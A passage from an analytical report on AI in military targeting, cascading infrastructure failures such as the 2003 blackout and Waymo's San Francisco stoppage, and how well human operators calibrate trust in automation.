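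These figures don't show how long anyone checked the Minab site. Planners can prepare targets weeks or years before a war, and the 24 hours are only the period in which the missiles hit. If a team had five days to finalise the list, one reviewer would have about 7 minutes per target and twenty would have 2 hours 24 minutes. The evidence of haste comes from the officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

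The calculation is more useful in reverse, for working out how many staff a given number of targets needs. If it takes two hours per target to find a recent image, search other databases and look for signs of civilian use, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours of work. Twenty-four people working 12-hour shifts would finish in about a week. A commander who wants the list in two days has to find more reviewers, strike fewer targets or accept weaker checks. Software that speeds up the search reduces the two hours, but the commander still faces this choice if all the time saved is used to add more targets.

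A low error rate can also hide a terrible mistake. If the school in Minab had been the only wrong target among 1,000, the process would have been right 99.9% of the time, slightly better than the 99.875% threshold for strike nominations in the earlier example. No one outside the military knows whether it was the only wrong target that day. The threshold also assumed that every error was equally harmful. Hitting a school full of children is far worse than hitting an empty building, so a planner should use a much stricter threshold wherever a mistake could kill many people.

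### The case for speed and its critics

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, and that people make the final decision on what to attack and when. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI across military operations and intelligence, and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

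Speed has military value against launchers that may drive off. It also matters in an opening assault, which may depend on surprise, because an enemy with a day's warning can move his missiles and disperse his commanders. Analysts can also use the time that software saves to make more careful checks.

Critics doubt that human approval will provide the protection the Pentagon claims. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said this approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A source familiar with military policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a person in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

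The chain calculation supports the critics on this point, because reviewers who look only quickly at the same data catch few errors. Cooper may be right that people made every final decision in Iran, but people also approved the strike on the school. His argument would be much stronger with figures on how often reviewers rejected a recommended target and how often they were right.

The evidence on whether faster targeting has harmed more civilians is thinner. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after American forces began using AI for targeting there. The increase alone doesn't show that AI was the cause, since the number of strikes or the kind of target may also have changed. But it puts the burden on the military to support any claim that faster targeting is also more careful.

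Much of the dispute depends on the kind of target. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. Under the threshold rule, the harm from delay can be very large for a moving launcher but is usually small for a building. Planners could therefore use a fast process for launchers and require a recent image and a search of other databases for every fixed site. Any site that hadn't passed these checks by the first day could wait for a later wave of strikes.

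## How failures spread through connected infrastructure

The error at Minab passed along one kill chain to one site. In infrastructure, a part that fails can also overload other parts that were working properly. Suppose four power lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a load of 320, so each carries 80. If one fails, the other three have to carry about 107 each, so they fail too and customers lose the whole supply. Engineers call this a cascade. If the load had been 240, the three remaining lines would have carried 80 each and customers would have kept their power.

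### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why some systems are prone to such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his terms, a system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. It is tightly coupled if its processes run fast, with little slack, and staff can't easily pause them or substitute one part for another.

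A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom disrupts another before someone corrects it. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can foresee most of the ways its parts interact. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine in a way nobody imagined and spread before operators understand them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought the design made them inevitable in the long run, even if rare.

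Perrow doubted that better management could prevent these accidents. Tight coupling requires staff to follow drilled procedures at once, while complexity requires them to stop and improvise, and an organisation can't easily prepare people for both. Extra alarms and backups also give the system more parts that can interact. He therefore wanted to make such systems simpler or less tightly coupled, and to abandon those, including nuclear power, whose accidents he thought society could not accept.

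### The reply from high-reliability research

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, federal air traffic control and the power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Staff trained constantly and reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations also kept spare people, time and equipment.

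The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. A good record also may not last. PG&E's equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's better. However, Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because an accident that is inevitable but rare might not happen for decades.

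Both theories have implications for machine learning, though neither was about it. Perrow's theory implies that AI should make large accidents more likely, even where the staff are excellent, because a learned model adds interactions that nobody planned and automatic responses leave less time to intervene. High-reliability theory implies that much depends on what the owner does with the time AI saves. The system should become safer if staff use that time to practise and to investigate oddities, and less safe if the owner cuts staff and runs the system closer to its limits.

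Comparing utilities that have the same AI but different amounts of practice and slack could help decide between the two. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would take many years because large accidents are rare.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread from Ohio across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The investigators' *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that 50 million people lived in the affected area. The software involved was conventional, not AI. The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*. FirstEnergy was the utility in northern Ohio, and the Midwest ISO (MISO) coordinated reliability across its region.

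| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | Wrong data about a power line disable MISO's tool for modelling the grid |
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generator near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm, and the alarm software stalls soon after |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects |
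| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm software stays frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 16:06 | A fourth line, now heavily overloaded, disconnects and sets off the cascade |

The alarm software stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. When the first server failed, the software moved, still stalled, to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. As in the British flight planning failure, the backup protected against a hardware failure but not against a fault that moved with the software.

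Automatic messages told the computer staff about both server failures, but the staff didn't tell the control room. After the restart, diagnostics showed every process running, so the staff believed they had solved the problem. They never asked the operators whether alarms were arriving.

The operators got no alert that their alarm system had failed, so they took the silence to mean that all was well. The rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbours, who now knew more about FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called to say that a line between them had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm about it and dismissed the report.

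NERC, the electricity industry's reliability body, faulted the operators in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) for going more than 90 minutes without suspecting the alarm system, even though no new alarms had arrived. A long gap between alarms can mean that the alarm system has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that alarms normally come at random, once every five minutes on average. The chance of a silent half hour is then e^(−6), or about 1 in 400. A timer set to half an hour would have alerted the operators well before the first line failed, and a test alarm sent through the whole system every minute would have alerted them sooner.

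MISO should have provided a second check on the grid. Its analyst corrected the wrong data in its monitoring tool by about 13:00, but forgot to turn the tool's automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Missing data from another line then caused more problems, and the tool wasn't fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The two organisations watching this part of the grid had lost their tools for unrelated reasons. Independent failures rarely overlap if staff notice each one within minutes, but these lasted for hours.

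The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it touched a tree. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under all three lines. As each line failed, more power shifted onto the remaining lines. After 16:06, protective devices disconnected lines and generators one after another to prevent physical damage, but this spread the blackout because each disconnection put more strain on the rest.

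Perrow's theory fits these last minutes well, because nobody had time to step in, but the high-reliability account fits the hour before them better. In the Task Force's simulations, the grid just before 15:05 could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Operators who questioned the lack of alarms and believed the warnings from neighbouring operators would have had some time to act. By about 15:46, the only way to prevent the blackout was to cut off customers using at least 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late.

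### The Waymo stoppage in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power.

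Three days after the outage, Waymo explained what had happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation that crossing is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation and a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

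A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the company's staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, they keep up and most cars wait only briefly. If requests rise by a third, to 24 a minute, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, a new request takes six minutes to answer, and the stopped cars are blocking the street.

Each car paused as a precaution, and a pause of a few seconds does almost no harm when a single car makes it on a quiet night. V, the threshold rule's term for the harm done by a check, was small when Waymo designed its procedure. During the outage, V included the delay to everyone behind the car, perhaps including an ambulance. The cars apparently kept requesting checks as if V were still small.

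A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to move particular cars first. This is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. For example, answering requests in the order they arrive could release a car at the back of a jam while the one at the front still waits.

Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the outage and the disabled signals. That is plausible, since ordinary drivers also had to cross junctions without working signals and police had to direct traffic by hand. But Waymo's account doesn't include how many cars stalled or how long they waited. If 1% of 7,000 crossings had ended in a long wait, there would have been 70 stoppages, and a few at busy junctions can hold up traffic across a large area. The company paused the service and sent cars back to its depots in waves.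 Service resumed on Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests to staff, but it also removes some checks. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many mistakes the staff had been catching, which Waymo didn't say. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's staff and update its training for first responders.

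Waymo said its old procedure had worked during smaller outages. Tests on one car, or even across a neighbourhood, would probably not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when many cars needed help at once. Waymo's strong crash record doesn't measure this problem, since a stalled car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

### How AI could link failures across a sector

Companies with no physical connection can still fail together if they use the same AI model or cloud provider. Suppose 100 utilities each lose an AI tool on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, an average of one utility loses its tool each day, and the chance that ten or more lose it on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 depend on one provider, they all lose the tool together on one day in 100. The average loss is the same, but on that day no utility can get help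 from a neighbour whose tool still works.

Mukkamala, who runs a security company, writes in *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover* that the three largest cloud companies receive about 67% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure. He also cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88% of business use of language models through direct software connections. These figures cover businesses in general, so they don't show how concentrated AI is in control rooms. Concentration also has benefits, because a large provider may suffer fewer outages than a small water company running its own server, and can correct a fault for all its customers at once.

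A supplier can become unavailable without breaking down. Mukkamala mentions a model company that sharply reduced a customer's access with less than five days' notice. A single Pentagon order to remove Claude from military products similarly affected many contractors.

Utilities that share a model could also make similar forecasting errors. Suppose ten utilities on one grid each forecast tomorrow's demand with a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 megawatts. The typical error in the total would be about 316 megawatts if their errors were uncorrelated, but 1,000 megawatts if they were perfectly correlated. For n forecasts, each with typical error σ, and a correlation of ρ between each pair of errors, the typical error in the total is σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

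| Correlation between errors | Typical error in total demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 316 megawatts |
| 0.5 | 742 megawatts |
| 1 | 1,000 megawatts |

A grid operator who assumes that forecast errors are independent would hold less than half the reserve needed if their correlation is 0.5. Errors may also be correlated across vendors, because vendors can use the same weather forecast. The operator can estimate the correlation from past errors and should include the most extreme days, when a shortage would do the most harm.

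Automated controllers can make a problem worse by reacting to one another. Suppose a power grid is 100 megawatts short and each controller, unaware of the others, adds enough power to cover 30% of the shortage. One controller would reduce the shortage to 70 megawatts. Ten would add 300 megawatts, creating a surplus of 200. If each then cuts supply by 30% of the surplus, together they remove 600 megawatts and leave a shortage of 400.

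If n controllers each correct a fraction k of the same imbalance at once, every round multiplies the imbalance by 1 − nk, so the swings die out only if nk is less than 2. When each corrects 30%, the swings die out with six controllers but grow with seven, even though each of the seven would pass a test on its own. Grid engineers have long dealt with this problem in conventional generators by setting each one's share of the correction. AI controllers from competing vendors would need a similar arrangement, and engineers would need to recheck it whenever a model changed.

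The last risk is that people lose the ability to take over. Staff at NATS could enter flight plans by hand, but at less than a tenth of the normal rate. Operators can also get out of practice. If an AI controller hands over to a person once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew handles a real handover about once every five years. A utility that wants a usable fallback has to rehearse it and keep enough trained people, even though both look unnecessary in years without a failure.

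### The Carnegie paper and New York's audit

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the fullest recent argument about these risks. They find that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications, and that it is spreading through US infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course.

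The paper emphasises that power companies and AI systems depend on each other. Power companies use AI, and AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. A utility's best AI tool for restoring power might run in a data centre that has lost its own supply. Backup generators would keep the centre running for a while, but they need fuel deliveries, which depend on open roads and working telephones. In 2003 some areas waited two days for power. The utility should therefore make sure it can restart the grid without the tool.

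Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. The comparison is reasonable, since a technology is hard to remove once staff and equipment depend on it. They also warn that a failed AI control system could cut off power and water, but this is a hypothetical scenario rather than a past accident.

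Regulators are only beginning to find out where utilities use AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) notes that as of August no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination of AI in the energy industry. On 17 September New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's gas, water and electric utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. At this stage the order is closer to an inventory than to a test of whether the systems work, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit.

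WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities are increasingly using AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. The commission's chairman said some uses may bring net benefits. Officials' concerns include privacy, misconfigured models and fabricated information, and one official called a possible AI failure in critical infrastructure "a new risk category". The first reports were due in mid-November. The commission intends to use them to decide what regulation is needed, but it does not appear to have published any findings from them.

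To judge how far a failure could spread, a regulator needs to know which utilities depend on the same supplier. Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned their state's regulator for an inquiry that would cover utilities' outside vendors and the level of human oversight of each AI system, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

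### How few failures are on record

AI has caused very few confirmed infrastructure failures. The Waymo stoppage is the clearest case of AI systems spreading a disruption, though a fire started the disruption. No public investigation appears to have traced a blackout or a loss of water supply to an AI model. Epic's sepsis model missed most cases at one hospital, but its errors didn't spread to other services. Predictions of a large AI-caused outage are therefore based on theory and on accidents with older software.

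The short record is only weak evidence of safety. Until this year, hardly any American regulators asked utilities where they used AI, so an investigator could easily have recorded an AI error as a software fault or an operator's mistake. Treating the lack of reports as good news would repeat the Ohio control room's error, but it would be equally wrong to assume that many hidden failures exist.

Infrastructure owners can find out how exposed they are before a disaster happens. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI to ensure that the failure of one component doesn't bring down whole systems. A regional exercise could withdraw one supplier's models simultaneously from every utility that uses them, with conventional controls ready to take over. If several utilities then asked for the same spare engineers, they would learn that their emergency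 plans could not all work at once.

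## Where operators trust too much or too little, and what corrects it

A utility that keeps conventional controls ready can still lose its supply if nobody in the control room realises the AI is wrong. Most safeguards in a power plant or a targeting cell depend at some point on a person rejecting bad output and acting on good output. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in simulations, and investigators of two air-defence accidents found that one crew had trusted its system too much and the other too little.

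### The aircraft identification experiment

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

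Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI think they understand it, while people who know nothing about it are wary.

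The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the size of the fall. In the paper's formula, the peak is at about 0.42 on a scale of AI background from 0 to 1, and at least three quarters of participants scored below it. The 16% applies to a score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the same formula gives about 19%. The raw averages also fall among the most knowledgeable people, so the decline may be real, but it is probably smaller than in the headline figures.

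Changing an answer can be the right choice, so a better measure is how often a change turned a wrong answer into a right one. Among people who had done poorly in practice, this share rose from about 50% for those who knew least about AI to nearly 70% for those who knew most. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which advice to follow, even if it hardly affects how often they follow it.

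People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they followed the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, and the description of the AI's testing made little difference to them. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answer about 20% of the time if told the AI had finished its testing and 16% if told it had not. The description also had less effect on people who distrusted AI in general, so good test results may do little to persuade the operators most likely to reject a sound system.

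### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

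The study also reports almost equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. The number of rounds suggests that these are percentages of all advice, correct or not, and that they count everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, even if that answer was already right. They therefore don't measure how often people rejected correct advice. About half the advice was correct, so both groups kept their answer after roughly 90% of correct advice.

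If people's first answers were right as often as in practice (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for civilians), then cadets whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice about half the time, and civilians about 80% of the time. These estimates are rough because the timed rounds were harder than practice, but they show that the two groups could differ greatly in how often they wrongly reject advice, despite their similar headline figures.

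The comparison has other limits. A participant who kept their answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI. The design could not measure errors of omission. The participants were students at computers rather than officers in danger, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

The results also don't show that lessons about AI caused the gap. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but once the analysis accounted for who was a cadet, knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Military training, the way West Point selects its students or the three years between the surveys could also explain the gap.

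Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as fully tested as when it was described as still in training. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, and both did no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible if the description were reliable, but cadets who do so could also be swayed by a vendor's unsupported claim of testing.

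### Whether stated trust predicts use

If people acted on their stated trust, a commander could find overreliance with a questionnaire. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, tested this with 17 Army aviators. The aviators managed four tasks at once in a simulator, in four trials of about five minutes each. Automation could take over any of the tasks, and it was 70% accurate in half of the trials and 90% accurate in the others.

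The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of accuracy, and neither their general trust in automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. The kind of task mattered more. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was heavier. More automation improved their scores but didn't make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept watching the automation.

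With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. Five minutes is also a short time to notice a difference in accuracy. Suppose an operator sees ten outputs and decides a system is good if at least eight are right. A system that is right 70% of the time will pass this test 38% of the time. With 50 outputs and a pass mark of 41, it would pass only about 4% of the time, but the operator would have to find out whether each output was right. In a real operation, that information may arrive days later or never.

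In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues had 22 Army drone operators at the same laboratory use a simulated target-finding aid for an hour. The aid was 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the other half. The groups' scores on two standard trust questionnaires didn't differ, but on a single question, operators with the better aid were more willing to believe it over themselves when they were uncertain. The researchers recorded how operators used the aid but didn't report the results, so the study doesn't show whether trust predicted use.

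In a study of 22 people, the most tired operators made the sharpest distinction between the good aid and the poor one. This is surprising, since tired people might seem likely to accept whatever a machine offers. But the researchers divided participants by aid and by three levels of fatigue, so the average group had fewer than four people. Pandemic restrictions kept the study short of its planned 34 participants. That is too few people to show that tired crews judge automation well.

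Trust may predict behaviour better if researchers ask about it at the moment of decision. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 28 people directed simulated rescue drones while the software's route suggestions alternated between good and poor. Participants could update a trust rating at any time. When their ratings were high, they more often behaved as if they trusted the suggestions, for example by accepting them without checking. Only five participants had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators, and the researchers worked for defence companies. Still, the difference from the aviator study makes sense, because a questionnaire after a trial averages over moments of high and low trust.

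An older experiment in industrial control suggests another reason why trust alone can be a poor predictor of how operators use a system. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with automatic or manual controls. The participants generally used the automatic controls when they trusted the automation more than themselves. Two operators who trust a system equally may therefore use it differently if one is more confident of doing the job by hand.

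The experiment used a simplified plant, and its operators faced none of the consequences of a real failure. Such experiments can also miss failures like the one in the Ohio control room in 2003, where operators had no bad advice to reject but wrongly took the absence of alerts to mean that nothing was wrong. For a fielded system, logs of what crews accept, check and reject are better evidence than survey answers, but someone also has to look for problems that never produced an alert.

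### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one destroyed a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot's software, which was conventional automation rather than machine learning, had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

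Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and crews followed established practice in accepting it. The Tornado did not appear as friendly because the battery received no valid identification signal from it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and little contact with other units that might have recognised the plane. British investigators also found that the battery crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms.

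False alarms deserved more attention because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, just as trucks outnumbered launchers in the earlier example. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine missiles. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 (an assumed rate, not a measured one), it would mark about four friendly aircraft as missiles during the war. Even if it recognised all nine real missiles, almost a third of the targets it marked as missiles would be friendly aircraft.

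Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of the Patriot incidents which concluded that complex technology increases the need for expert operators. That is a reason not to respond to such accidents by automating more and reducing the crew's role. An expert is most useful when the software's categories don't fit what is in the sky, and a crew that has practised only the standard drill may not notice the mismatch.

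### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew decided the plane was an F-14 fighter descending to attack, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing and sending a civilian identification code.

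Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. That seems to overstate what Aegis did. The Navy's inquiry found that the system's data were correct, but the crew still had to interpret them. The large screens that senior officers watched didn't show altitude, so the officers relied on others to read it out. An operator also reported a military identification code, which may have come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch, and they were fighting a gun battle at the same time.

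Advice to trust automation less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner, and advice to trust it more could have had the reverse effect. Both crews needed a quick way to check a claim against other evidence. This could have been a link to a unit tracking friendly flights for the Patriot crew, and a large, clear display of the aircraft's altitude over the previous few minutes for the Vincennes crew.

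### How the F-16's collision avoidance earned trust

Pilots have good reasons to distrust software that takes the controls, but the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. It is conventional software that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including one who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

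The system's design made it easier to trust. Its engineers prioritized doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way over preventing every crash, so the system acts only at the last moment and the pilot can override it. Unnecessary activations during low flying or combat would have given pilots a reason to switch it off. When the system did prevent a crash, the feedback was unusually clear, because a recording shows where the aircraft was heading and how little time was left before impact.

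The saves can't establish a failure rate because they count only successes. Most military AI also gives operators much less feedback than collision avoidance does. A pilot soon learns whether a pull-up was necessary, but an analyst may never learn what was inside a truck. Operators will therefore probably take longer to learn from experience alone how far to trust a target detector than a collision-avoidance system.

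Operators may reject a system even when it performs well. Wilson and colleagues mention Army operators who reject the Shadow drone's highly reliable automatic landing and land it by hand, which requires a long checklist and increases the risk of error. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend introducing military AI gradually, starting in training, so that operators get to know it before lives depend on it. The article is an opinion piece without test data, but the approach lets operators see the system succeed and fail when mistakes do less harm.

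### Why rare failures are hard to catch

An operator who finds an error in every tenth output has a reason to keep checking. If only one output in 10,000 is wrong, he may work for months without finding one, and checking starts to feel pointless. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

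People also miss objects more often when those objects are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If reviewers of an AI system behaved the same way, they would miss 16% of its errors when 10% of its outputs were wrong, leaving 16 errors per 1,000 outputs. If the vendor reduced the error rate to 1%, the reviewers would miss 30% of the errors, leaving 3 per 1,000. A tenfold improvement in the software would therefore cut the remaining errors only about fivefold. A safety case that used the same miss rate for both systems would be too optimistic.

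People may also take more risks because they feel safer. Christianson and colleagues cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and followed the car in front more closely. They also describe drivers who fell asleep while a driver-assistance system was steering. A military unit could respond to a better detector in the same way, by giving each analyst more video to watch. This may be worthwhile, but it gives up some of the safety the detector added.

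### What a reviewer needs

A human reviewer provides a useful check only if they have time to examine the output, evidence that could reveal an error, and the authority to stop the action. During the first day of strikes on Iran, for example, a single specialist would have had 86 seconds per target. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't verify the advice by looking more carefully.

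Suppose a reviewer has enough time for 80% of errors, has evidence that would reveal 60% of them, notices the problem in 80% of cases where he has both, and can stop the action 90% of the time. If these are independent, he prevents about 35% of errors (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9), and that is the realistic value of r in the threshold rule. Telling reviewers to be more careful would raise it to at most 43%, even if their attention became perfect. Giving them revealing evidence, such as a recent satellite image, for 95% of errors would raise it to 55%.

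A reviewer's authority depends partly on what happens if he does nothing. An unsure reviewer can withhold approval if the system waits for it, but if the system proceeds unless someone objects, he has to act quickly against a recommendation that his superiors may expect him to follow. An organisation that wants real objections should therefore protect people whose objections turn out to be wrong, because punishing one unnecessary delay can discourage many useful ones.

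### Training and displays

Each of the usual remedies has a cost, and most of them deal with only one of the two errors.

| Remedy | Error it is meant to reduce | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training that includes failures | Following wrong advice | Training time, and perhaps too much suspicion |
| Confidence scores | Both | More misplaced trust if the scores are wrong |
| Explanations | Both | Reading time, and explanations that persuade without informing |
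| Stating limitations | Mostly following wrong advice | Little, but operators may forget or ignore them |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Following wrong advice | Slower work, and people may cling to their first answer |
| Planted test errors | Following wrong advice and overlooking what the system missed | Extra work, and the risk that a planted error affects a real decision |

Some evidence from process control supports letting operators experience an aid's errors during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced a few of the aid's errors in training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that errors were possible. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Because the experiment was small, it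 is better evidence that such training increases checking than that it reduces accidents.

Instructors also have to avoid teaching the wrong error rate. If they set a simulator to err in one case out of five to keep a lesson interesting, trainees may expect the same from a system that errs once in 100 cases, and reject good advice. Trainees should learn the measured error rate separately, and use the simulated failures to learn which conditions cause errors. A crew that knows its detector makes more errors in snow can check it more often then and save time in other conditions.

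Confidence scores can direct an operator's attention in the same way, if they are accurate. Suppose a detector gives 800 outputs a score of 95% and 200 a score of 60%. If the scores are accurate, it makes 40 errors in the first group and 80 in the second. An operator who checks only the 200 lower-scored outputs, a fifth of the total, and catches 80% of the errors in them removes 64 of the 120 errors.

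If the 800 outputs with high scores are right only 70% of the time, they contain 240 errors. An operator who relies on the scores checks only the other 200 outputs and misses three quarters of the errors. The Air Force's overconfident missile detector would have had this effect. Before showing scores to operators, the owner should compare the scores with how often the outputs are correct in local conditions, and withhold them if the two don't match.

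Earlier research on explainable AI (XAI), summarised in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations made systems seem more transparent and trustworthy but did not reliably improve decisions. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, especially if a language model wrote both the answer and the explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently.

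### Stating limitations

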